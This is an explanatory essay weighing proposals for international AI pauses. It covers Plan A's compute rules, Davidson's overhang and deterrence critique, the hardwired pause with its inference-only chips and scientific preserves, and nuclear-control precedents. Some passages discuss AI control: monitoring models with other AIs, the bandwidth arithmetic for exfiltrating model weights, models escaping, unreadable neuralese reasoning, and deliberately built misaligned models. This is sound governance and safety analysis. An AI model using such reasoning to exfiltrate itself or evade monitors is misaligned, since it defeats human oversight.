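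### Would publication spread the most dangerous ideas?

Anyone can use a published method, including people who are hiding chips. One commenter expects researchers to eventually find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter proposes nearly the opposite of Plan A. Only researchers with security clearances would learn advanced methods, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, and spreading the knowledge would be a serious crime. The American government has restricted publication about military radar in this way since the Second World War. Google researchers, by contrast, openly published the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses.

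One of the authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. The author was open to stricter controls if governments were willing to impose them and could reduce that harm. Another participant objected to secrecy because, if inspectors from both countries knew about a very efficient algorithm, both governments could run it secretly, and each would have to trust the other not to. The commenter who wanted secrecy accepted that this would be very bad, but thought it better than letting everybody have the algorithm, because any delay gives people more time to find a way out.

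Research on how methods behave at different scales somewhat supports the case made in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that work better the more computing power a developer has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that switching to the transformer from the design it replaced was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute for training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which the transformer was introduced gives about 91-fold. Someone with a few chips in a basement would therefore gain much less from a similar discovery than a large laboratory would.

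That protects the world from hobbyists better than from governments. At the chip speed used earlier for MIRI's cluster limit, 500,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly eight times the largest training runs of 2025. A hidden project of that size could use most of the methods published by companies operating legally. The past may also be a poor guide to a single exceptional discovery. A commenter on Zvi's post about the plan defended its model by arguing that sudden breakthroughs that work with little computing power have been rare, but MIRI's research ban is based on the concern that one might be enough.

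Other critics worry that published methods could make existing open models dangerous. Another points out that if governments publish methods for three years and then decide they were wrong, they can stop publishing new ones but can't take back the old ones. This is awkward for the plan, which favors chips over methods because governments can take chips away.

In a discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors wrote that total transparency was "NOT a load bearing part" of it and mentioned a weaker version, filtered transparency. If regulators withheld only the most dangerous methods, they would keep some of the public scrutiny and give less help to hidden projects, but they would have to recognise a dangerous method before its inventors published it.

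### A pause at the level of top experts

In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, at about the level of the most capable people in every field. They then run millions or billions of copies of these models, many of them on alignment research. AI 2040 chooses this level because it judges that people could still control such models even if the models tried to escape. The countries would stop at a lower level if control failed sooner, and would wait longer if alignment took more than the couple of years AI 2040 expects.

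AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Teams would keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Guards would check everyone for storage devices on the way out. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned models, under especially strict controls, to see what they tried to do. If a model did escape, the authorities would be prepared to bargain with it.

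Astral Codex Ten adds that the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out through them would take decades. Such slow connections may be hard to combine with the plan's economy. If a million copies each sent customers ten words a second, at about six bytes a word, 60 megabytes would leave every second, enough to carry out a 10-terabyte model in about two days. Making that take 20 years would mean limiting the flow to about 16 kilobytes a second, which would also stop the models doing their jobs. Unless that work stayed inside the data centres, monitors would have to judge the content of what the models sent, rather than just limit the amount.

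The economy still grows very quickly in the 2030s. AIs take over most office work, and a citizen's dividend replaces wages. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Governments keep most of the new factories and robots in special economic zones, where all parties can monitor them. Krier doubts that anything like this will happen so soon, because AIs that can perform a task in principle still need reliable robots, legal permission and companies able to use them. If he is right, members would have less to lose by leaving the agreement, and a cheater would have fewer robots and factories to exploit.

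In about 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI can refuse an order to launch a pointless attack. The AIs then begin an intelligence explosion under their own supervision. Alexander says this happens immediately only to keep the story moving. If the AIs asked for another 60 years to be sure, he would give them that time.

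That final step depends on AIs having sound judgment about values as well as technical skill. A commenter complained that in the scenario this judgment seemed to come automatically with intelligence. One author agreed that it might be very hard to achieve and would not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan relies mainly on giving many people many years to work with human-level AIs, but it gives no clear test for when the AIs' judgment is good enough to trust.

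### Why the authors rank a long shutdown second

The scenario also includes Plan S, a shutdown that might last for decades. AI 2040 describes it in much less detail than Plan A and deliberately leaves its ending vague. The plan's main disadvantage, according to the paper, is that the deal would probably break down eventually and the race would resume. The New START nuclear treaty lapsed in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect. Alexander adds that a long shutdown would give a hidden project more time to succeed, that better chips would make cheating easier, and that the world would still face other risks, such as engineered pandemics, without the help of advanced AI.

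One of the authors also argues that even if AI development restarted slowly after a shutdown, the world would gain less from the deal, because it would have done little useful work with strong AIs in the meantime. This applies the general argument for putting safe research first to a particular timetable. But the authors hold this view tentatively. When a critic explained why a near-total ban on AI research seemed better, one of them replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

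The most interesting challenge came from a commenter who would use the shutdown to dismantle the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the machines used in them, and would disperse the engineers. The commenter thinks that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training the most advanced AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another agreement. A long pause might also give the great powers time to become friendlier. France and Germany were still bitter rivals in 1926 but now cooperate closely.

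An author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A government with 100,000 hidden chips might have a decisive advantage if everybody else had given up their chips, though it would have no great advantage in a world full of advanced AI. By 2040, while the legal negotiations dragged on, it could have improved its methods 10- or 100-fold and be a few years from automating AI research.

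The commenter was less worried about this. They thought governments willing to destroy their own factories would probably be too frightened of AI to cheat, and would have a better than 70% chance of catching anyone who did. Hidden chips would wear out in about five years and could not be replaced. Even if a secret project succeeded, there would be no robot factories or drone armies to take over, whereas under Plan A there would be many of both.

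Plan S as written would not get these benefits, because chip factories could apparently keep expanding. Another commenter called that a mistake, since it could make the eventual race faster than if nobody had stopped.

Several commenters wanted to use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic selection, so that wiser researchers could solve alignment later. One of the authors thought this mattered less than its supporters believed, because smarter people might race faster. Many of the people building advanced AI are already very intelligent. The same author estimated that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, which is longer than the authors expect most agreements to last.

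### Davidson's calculation

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but he compares its data centres to dry tinder, and the numbers behind the comparison are alarming. The plan slows software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Its own figures put this growth at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of five) from 2030 to 2033, and 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that the stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in total.

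The authors also estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of *C* since 2030, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ *C*).

In 2033 that gives 5² = 25, and in 2040 it gives 5⁴ = 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

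A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time no matter how many chips are available. The last column of the table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a tenth of the year's work can't be sped up.

| Year of collapse | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion | Length if a tenth can't be hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
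| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours | 37 days |

With even this small allowance, the 2040 explosion takes five weeks instead of 14 hours, and a collapse in 2040 is only slightly worse than one in 2033. Governments could do much more in five weeks, but they would still have only about a tenth of the time they would have had without the deal. Nobody knows how much of the work would be hard to speed up.

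Unused methods would add to the danger from the extra chips. Researchers would keep discovering methods that the Consortium published but forbade companies to use, and a government that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. A leader who feared that any one of them might have superintelligence within a week would be tempted to act first, so the overhang could help cause the collapse as well as making it worse.

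How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would kill everyone with 99% probability, making a later one 100 times faster can hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented any such explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. People who are fairly optimistic about unregulated AI therefore have the strongest reason to worry about the plan's data centres.

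The same rule about compute also supports one of the claims in "AI 2040: Plan A". With 1/200 of the chips, a hidden project would be about 40 times slower than a legal one using the same methods, so it would need decades to do what the legal project does in a year. Better methods would shorten that time, which is why leaks and publication matter so much.

### Destroying each other's data centres

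AI 2040: Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction in case the agreement collapses. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If China found the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. Asked about Mongolia's small electricity supply, one author said that new power stations would have to be built alongside the data centres.

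The idea resembles a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks complained that Plan A had not cited the proposal, and its authors agreed to add a footnote. Hendrycks and his co-authors favored deterrence partly because they thought AI projects were already easy to sabotage, whereas Plan A would deliberately make them easier to destroy.

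Davidson has three doubts about whether this would work. The first is that inspectors might take too long to notice a violation. If an intelligence explosion lasts a few days, a country that hid one for that long might already have won, or might have copied its new models and methods to a safe place. The country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for gaps in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though people trying to fix those gaps would need AIs to study them too.

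Detection also gets harder as the number of chips grows. A commenter quotes the plan's standard as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. If total compute grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, the unverified 0.1% would be ten times the world's entire 2030 stock.

His second doubt is whether the attack would work. A cheating government might disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would forbid each country to keep any military presence near its own data centres, or near the country that hosts them. A third power would also make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop a European project only with China's help, and couldn't stop one that China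 had joined.

Davidson worries most that governments might not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side has a reason not to attack, because the other would retaliate, but Plan A needs the victim of cheating to attack even though it expects retaliation. If China discovered an American violation and destroyed the data centres in Mongolia, the United States would destroy those in Canada, and both economies would suffer enormously. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep their computers and China would still have some chance of winning.

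Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because chip factories could soon replace them and robots could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore also puts the factories and robots in zones that the other country can easily attack, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against carrying out the threat to be vastly greater. A leader who hesitated for a few days might act too late.

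As a possible fix, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval once they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry. Such a system would be needed only once the overhang was large, and a mistake at that point would do enormous damage.

The authors knew about these dangers before they published, because Davidson had commented on a draft, and they later described his criticism as constructive. Their preference for chips over methods already depends on the deterrent, since it applies to a deal that both sides can reverse by destroying hardware. A reader of Davidson's essay, published by the research group Forethought, thinks sufficiently good verification could solve most of the problems he raises. Verification would help most with the first problem. Even perfect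 inspectors couldn't make a government destroy most of its own economy, but both sides might be less likely to cheat if they were certain of being caught.

### Freezing the hardware first

Davidson would reverse the order, with governments first banning the construction of new chip factories and data centres, then letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. The stock of chips would stay roughly constant, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with about as much computing power as the world had when it signed. Governments would also find it easier to stop whenever a model alarmed them.

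This has a drawback for safety. With more chips, developers can make a model smarter by making it larger while it still reasons in words. If they can't add chips, they are more likely to turn to neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. The looped design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests developers may take this route even while the supply of chips is growing. Davidson thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align such models, perhaps with help from weaker models whose reasoning they can read, but he agrees that readable reasoning is a big advantage.

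Unlike chips, methods can also leak. Davidson would tighten security and prioritise methods that work only with a great deal of computing power. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on other machines. The transformer's figures suggest that some methods do favour large projects, but researchers may not keep finding them.

Readers at Forethought also warned that a new way of learning might let AI acquire skills from far fewer examples, and that nobody could predict how capable that AI would become. They added that governments would have to agree constantly about which research was acceptable, which is harder than counting chips. Davidson's proposal would therefore rely even more than Plan A on the regulators whom critics of Plan A already expect to fail.

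A commenter on the announcement suggested a similar plan, called Plan A*, that would heavily restrict the supply of chips. The commenter expected methods to keep improving, but slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Officials would be better able to carry out this plan because they wouldn't have to stop most new ideas. But it would give up much of the extra computing power that Plan A would use for alignment research and the economy.

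Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and suspects the authors aren't either. He argues for freezing hardware first because it leaves more options open. Governments that started with a freeze could build more data centres later if they found they couldn't align models with unreadable reasoning. Governments that built the data centres first and then found that their deterrent didn't work would have to tear down some of the most valuable property in the world.

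"AI 2040: Plan A" also puts a high value on being able to reverse course, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its argument is about what is physically possible, since people can destroy chips but can't unlearn an idea, while Davidson's is about what governments would agree to do. His own example is discouraging for Plan A on that point, because Nvidia got its way over export rules whose cost was tiny compared with that of losing most data centres. The same industry would strongly oppose a freeze, but only once, before the new factories existed and before whole populations depended on them for income.

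### What China would gain

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China. The United States now has a large lead in computing power and methods. Under the plan, China would learn the methods because companies would have to publish them, and by 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China might well win the race, because it is much better at building things quickly. Davidson fears that this could end in a single dictator ruling the world.

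As a partial safeguard, the plan has each country keep some chips in "cold storage", where the other couldn't attack them. These would be divided according to each country's share before the deal, so the United States would own 80% of them and China 8%. If both sides carried out their threats, the ratio of Chinese to American compute would fall from roughly 1:2 back to 1:10. But China would still have caught up on methods, and probably on chip technology.

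The safeguard makes China's threat less credible. If Chinese leaders attacked the American data centres, they would give up a fairly even race for one in which they were far behind. Larger Chinese reserves would make the threat more credible but leave the United States weaker after a collapse. Davidson would like a version of the plan that does more to preserve the present balance of power, but in the story the prospect of an enforced tie is one of the main reasons China signs. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI by much more than it would increase the danger of Chinese dominance.

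## The hardwired pause and its scientific preserves

Davidson would freeze the number of chips in the world. A working paper of October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions, goes further. It proposes replacing the chips with ones that can't train a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of current abilities. The researchers call this a hardwired pause and think it could last ten years or more. People would keep using the AI they already had, and some research would continue at protected sites called scientific preserves. The proposal is the clearest attempt so far to combine a long delay with protected research.

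The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at Berkeley, helped to write the paper and summarise it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). Mint published the same article in English.

Under their plan, governments would order chip factories to switch from training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells for large data centres, to inference-only chips. Inference means running a finished model, as OpenAI's computers do when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Meanwhile, inspectors would register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody trained new frontier models on them. Governments would phase out these chips once there were enough inference-only chips to replace them.

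Holliday told Nautilus that the paper considers only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. He thinks the United States could stop alone for a while, which might interest China, but the full ten years would need both countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between a leader and a follower six months behind, suggests that a lone pause would have to be short. In its baseline, the leader can wait at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29%. If both sides pause for 36 months and comply, the chance is 2.3%. If the final rush to very powerful AI would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, these figures rise to 49% and 10.3%, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than either figure alone.

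### What training needs and inference does not

When a model runs, numbers flow through it in one direction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the result to the next. Training adds a return journey. The chips measure the error *L* in the model's output, work backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and then adjust every weight *W* slightly:

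*W* ← *W* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The chips repeat this step many times. They have to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, write new weights at every step and keep extra numbers for each weight. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, whereas a compressed model can run on half a byte. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 16 terabytes for training and half a terabyte for running. Thousands of chips must also combine their corrections after each step, so training needs fast connections between them.

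Inference-only chips are awkward to design because training a model and running one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip that can multiply any two tables quickly can help to train a model. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training requires, and could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards.

The most thorough way to do this is to burn one model's weights into the silicon, so that nobody can change them. The company Taalas already makes such chips. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), they produce about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. Few customers now want a chip that the next model will make obsolete. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove this problem, because no new model would replace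 the one on the chip.

Less drastic restrictions would be easier to evade. If designers only removed the backward pass, a determined developer could still train a model by changing its weights slightly at random, running it, and keeping the changes that helped. This is inefficient, but the plan would make cheap, fast chips for running models widely available. Training today also includes long periods in which a model attempts problems before its weights are adjusted. If inference-only chips accepted any model, a developer could do that part legally and use a small hidden cluster only for the adjustments. Restricting chips to approved models therefore matters at least as much as removing the operations used for training.

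When American export rules restricted chips suited to training, Nvidia sold China the H20, which has slower arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* objects that this left China well equipped for inference. Supporters of the hardwired pause would welcome that, but the chip is only a half measure, because a company with enough H20s can still train models on them.

### Why governments could control the supply

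As under Plan A, governments would find new chips much easier to control than old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. The best of them depend on ASML's lithography machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to transport. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to making everything at home but still needs foreign components.

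*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this could change if production spread to more places. A cheaper way of making chips, without today's enormous factories, would make the plan much harder to enforce, though the paper calls that possibility speculative.

Controlling the factories wouldn't make the pause irreversible, because the plants making inference-only chips could presumably return to the old designs, which Nvidia would still have. A useful measure is breakout time, which is how long a state that abandoned an agreement would need to obtain what the agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar design for AI and argues that the Iran deal failed for reasons mostly unrelated to that design.

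If companies keep chips that can train models and only promise to use them for inference, they could break that promise and start training almost immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions such a rule as one way to enforce a temporary pause. Once the training-capable chips were gone, a state would have to manufacture, ship and install perhaps 100,000 new ones before it could train a model like OpenAI's Astra. Chips take months to make, and a new data centre usually takes longer to build. Other governments might therefore have a year or more to respond, though they would have less time if the state had kept some of its old chips.

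### The years before the old chips are gone

At first, however, the training-capable chips would all still exist, and companies would need most of them to serve their customers. Governments would cut off services people rely on if they scrapped the chips too early, but keeping them for years would leave a short breakout time.

Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes it hard to hide. He estimates that Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a data centre larger than Central Park. Anyone trying to go well beyond Astra would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while disguising what they were for. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Expensive chips also leave records, since an American business that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a deduction. Tax records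 are a good way to find a cluster that a bank has forgotten, but a government can keep a secret military project out of them.

The chips could give inspectors some help. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations and the data it exchanges with other chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that regulators could add limits set by a licence. MIRI's draft and If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* require governments to switch off every chip that inspectors can't verify, but governments might hesitate if half the country's offices were using those chips.

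Fithian concedes that the verification tools will take time to become reliable. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says the United States cannot today confirm with confidence that China has stopped. He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete chip census.

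Chipmakers would have mixed feelings about the plan. Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% on 14 September, after several AI executives called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Analysts told the paper that companies could keep selling their current models during a pause. A hardwired pause would give chipmakers new chips to sell, so they might oppose it less than a simple ban on production. Their customers would like it less, because governments would retire hardware they had just bought.

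### How better methods wear down a hardware limit

Like a cap on training compute, the limit on hardware becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Eichengreen and colleagues say the length of the pause depends on how fast algorithms improve, and that better algorithms could make cheating easier to hide.

If methods became three times as efficient each year, after ten years they would be

3¹⁰ = 59,049

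times as efficient. A training run that took 100,000 chips at the start would then take two. But merely repeating Astra's training would gain a cheat little, because Astra already exists. Suppose instead that the model everybody fears would take 100 times as much compute as Astra, or 10 million chips for five months, using the methods available when the pause began. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the time until *n* hidden chips could train it in five months is

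*T* = ln(10,000,000 / *n*) / ln *g*.

The last column below uses a cluster size of *n* = 1,000 and, for simplicity, treats all chips as equal. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether spies would find a cluster that small.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Total after ten years | Chips then needed to repeat Astra | Chips then needed for the feared model | Years until 1,000 chips can train it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
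| 1.25 times | 9 | 10,700 | 1,070,000 | 41 |
| 1.5 times | 58 | 1,700 | 173,000 | 23 |
| 2 times | 1,024 | 98 | 9,800 | 13 |
| 3 times | 59,049 | 2 | 170 | 8 |

If methods improve threefold a year, the hardware limit fails before the ten years are up. It lasts the full term only if they improve by less than about 2.5 times a year. If the feared model needed only ten times Astra's compute, that maximum would fall to about 2 times a year.

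Retiring the old chips helps, because a cheat couldn't replace any that broke. If a fifth of the cheat's chips failed each year, the hidden cluster's effective power wouldn't grow unless methods improved more than 1.25-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, it would grow 2.4-fold a year, or about 6,300-fold over the decade. So chip failure is too slow to solve the problem unless progress in methods nearly stops.

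### Would methods improve that quickly during a pause?

Progress would probably be slower during a hardwired pause, because almost nobody could run the large experiments that AI companies use to test new methods. An idea that works in a small model often fails in a big one, so researchers might have hundreds of promising ideas and no way to tell which would work at the scale of Astra. If, as Epoch AI suggests, much past progress came from methods that work best with a great deal of compute, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would also get much less than the full benefit of that progress.

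Chinese AI companies provide some evidence of how much developers rely on experiments done elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and obtain other secrets. If the leading laboratories stopped, Chinese companies would lose much of that help.

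But a breakthrough might not need large experiments. In a LessWrong discussion, Tarleton expects that researchers could find a much more efficient approach through theory alone, though not on any particular schedule. Inference-only chips could help them by running millions of copies of existing models that read papers, propose algorithms and check proofs. Holliday is right that these models couldn't train their successors on such chips, but they could still design one and leave the plans for someone with hidden hardware, or for everyone when the pause ended. A treaty could try to prevent this with legal limits on algorithm research, like those in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*.

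Capabilities could also rise without further training if users let a model think for longer or run many copies on one task. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to focus on how people run them, and limits on training matter less. If Astra's generation of models is already too dangerous to use widely, building more chips to run them is the wrong policy.

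### Safety research without training

What people learn during the pause therefore matters a great deal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows this with a simple model in which existing AI carries some risk *w* per month, even when nobody is improving it. If computing power isn't growing, a pause of *δ* months that teaches nothing changes the total risk by

Δ*H* = *δw*,

which is always an increase. In the paper's main scenario, where compute does grow, pausing for 12 months at the start adds 0.028 of risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A hardwired pause stops most growth in training compute on purpose, so it can't count on the same saving. If the risk of waiting stayed constant for ten years, it would add up to 0.28, equivalent to about a 25% chance of disaster. The size of *w* is an assumption, but the reasoning applies to any pause in which people go on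 using risky models and learn nothing about making them safe.

Plenty of safety research needs only inference, including escape tests, control evaluations and the study of written reasoning. Researchers could also have thousands of copies of a model check one another's alignment proofs. Fast, cheap chips would let them run far more of these tests than they can today.

Looking inside a model would be harder. Researchers need to see the numbers it computes internally, and a chip with the weights burned in might output only the final text unless its designers added a way to read those numbers. Many tools that trace which parts of a model caused an answer also use a backward pass through the network, which an inference-only chip can't run.

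If the restrictions worked, these chips couldn't run experiments that change a model. Researchers couldn't deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether their tests caught it. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied couldn't work either, because they improved models by retraining them. Even routine repairs would be a problem. If somebody discovered in the fourth year that an approved model would help design a virus when asked in Finnish, its developer might need training-capable chips to correct it, and then new chips for every customer whose model was hardwired.

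Such work doesn't necessarily need a giant data centre. All the training in the main study by Chen and colleagues took about 800 chip-hours, which a preserve with 100 old chips could do in eight hours.

### What the scientific preserves would be

Eichengreen and colleagues devote only one sentence of their article to the preserves. They write that, with enough cooperation, it might be possible to create internationally governed places where researchers could use training-capable chips for "declared, transparent research workloads". Users would presumably have to announce what they planned to run, and outsiders could check that they ran it.

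That sentence leaves most of the decisions open. "Internationally governed" could mean a single world laboratory or several national sites with foreign inspectors. American and Chinese officials might each have a veto over experiments, as in MIRI's draft, or a scientific board might decide. "Transparent" could mean that inspectors see the code or that everyone does, but publication would give people running hidden clusters any better methods found in the preserves.

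The article doesn't reserve the sites for safety research either. It brings them up in answer to the objection that the plan would slow AI down. Many others would apply to use them. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a separate proposal to stop making AI chips for training clusters, acknowledges that this would disrupt weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing. Inference-only chips couldn't easily replace general-purpose chips for such work, so meteorologists and alignment researchers might compete for the same preserve.

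The most important missing rule is which models a preserve may train. If it can only modify existing models and train small ones, the hardwired pause is a halt that still gives researchers decent laboratories. If it can train models stronger than any outside, the pause contains a controlled slowdown, which brings the difficulties of deciding how strong a model may be.

A limit on the number of chips wouldn't settle this for long. Suppose a preserve has 1,000 chips and may use them for runs of up to five months. If methods improve threefold each year, the preserve could repeat Astra's training after a little over four years, and go beyond it soon afterwards, without buying more chips. Its managers would have to remove chips regularly or judge each run by what it was likely to produce.

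### Theft and the race for access

The preserves would hold some of the last legal chips able to train advanced AI, which would make them obvious targets. The inference-only chips outside would offer some protection because a thief who copied a new model's weights couldn't run it on chips that accepted only approved models. Stolen training methods would also be useless to someone without chips that could train a model. This is an advantage over supervised research in a world full of ordinary AI chips. But it wouldn't help against the most dangerous thief, a government with a secret stock of old AI chips.

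A host country could seize a preserve's chips openly. If a preserve in Nevada had 50,000 chips and the rest of the world had scrapped theirs, American soldiers could take it over in an afternoon, so the United States would have a breakout time of zero. Dividing the chips between the United States and China would stop either country from getting such a lead, but would let both restart the race immediately. Small preserves are safer, because seizing 1,000 chips would gain a country little until methods had improved roughly a hundredfold.

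Nuclear history is a weaker reason to attempt an agreement than Eichengreen and colleagues suggest. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American protection persuaded allies not to build nuclear weapons, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less. Peaceful research has also aided proliferation, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

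Even honest members would compete for places in the preserves. Scientists who had spent six years in one would know how to train the next generation of models when the pause ended, and a country that had sent none would start far behind. Companies would have a similar interest. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists, and those companies would have the best claim to repair their own models on the remaining chips. Fixed quotas for countries and an open application process would reduce the advantage but would also admit more people who could take methods home.

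The preserves could still be worth having even if they weakened the hardware limit somewhat faster. Suppose that methods would improve by a factor of 1.5 a year without them, and that experiments in the preserves raised this to 2. In the table, the time until a cluster of 1,000 chips could train the feared model would fall from 23 years to 13. This trade is worthwhile only if the preserves make safety research more than 1.7 times as fast. Allowing work on finding and repairing faults in existing models might well be worthwhile, especially if the preserves kept their training methods secret. Training ever larger models there would have to speed up safety research much more, because it would also supply the large experiments whose absence was slowing everyone else down.

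## Research under an international authority

Eichengreen and colleagues don't say who would run their scientific preserves or decide what counts as acceptable research there. Governments faced the same questions with two earlier technologies. In 1946 American officials proposed that an international agency carry out all the world's dangerous nuclear work itself. In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons but left each country free to study defences against them. The nuclear plan never took effect, and the biological ban did not stop the largest germ weapons programme in history.

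### Why the planners of 1946 distrusted inspection

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US secretary of state set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its chairs were Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. They gave most of the work to a panel of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. By March, the panel had finished its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

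The consultants first looked for a system of inspection that would make a ban on atomic weapons safe, but decided that none would work as long as each country developed atomic energy for itself. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. A government could legally build up the mines, factories and trained staff it needed for a bomb, then divert them to making one in a crisis.

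The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the plants that processed them, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do work that the consultants thought safe, such as running certain power reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants wanted any plan to provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other countries to respond.

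They also thought an agency that only policed other people's work would be a poor one, because able scientists would want to join an organisation that made discoveries. Acheson's committee agreed, and wrote in its covering letter that an agency with merely police-like powers offered little hope of security.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. They proposed spreading its plants among countries so that, if each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would gain a decisive lead. Dividing an AI preserve's chips between rivals would follow the same logic.

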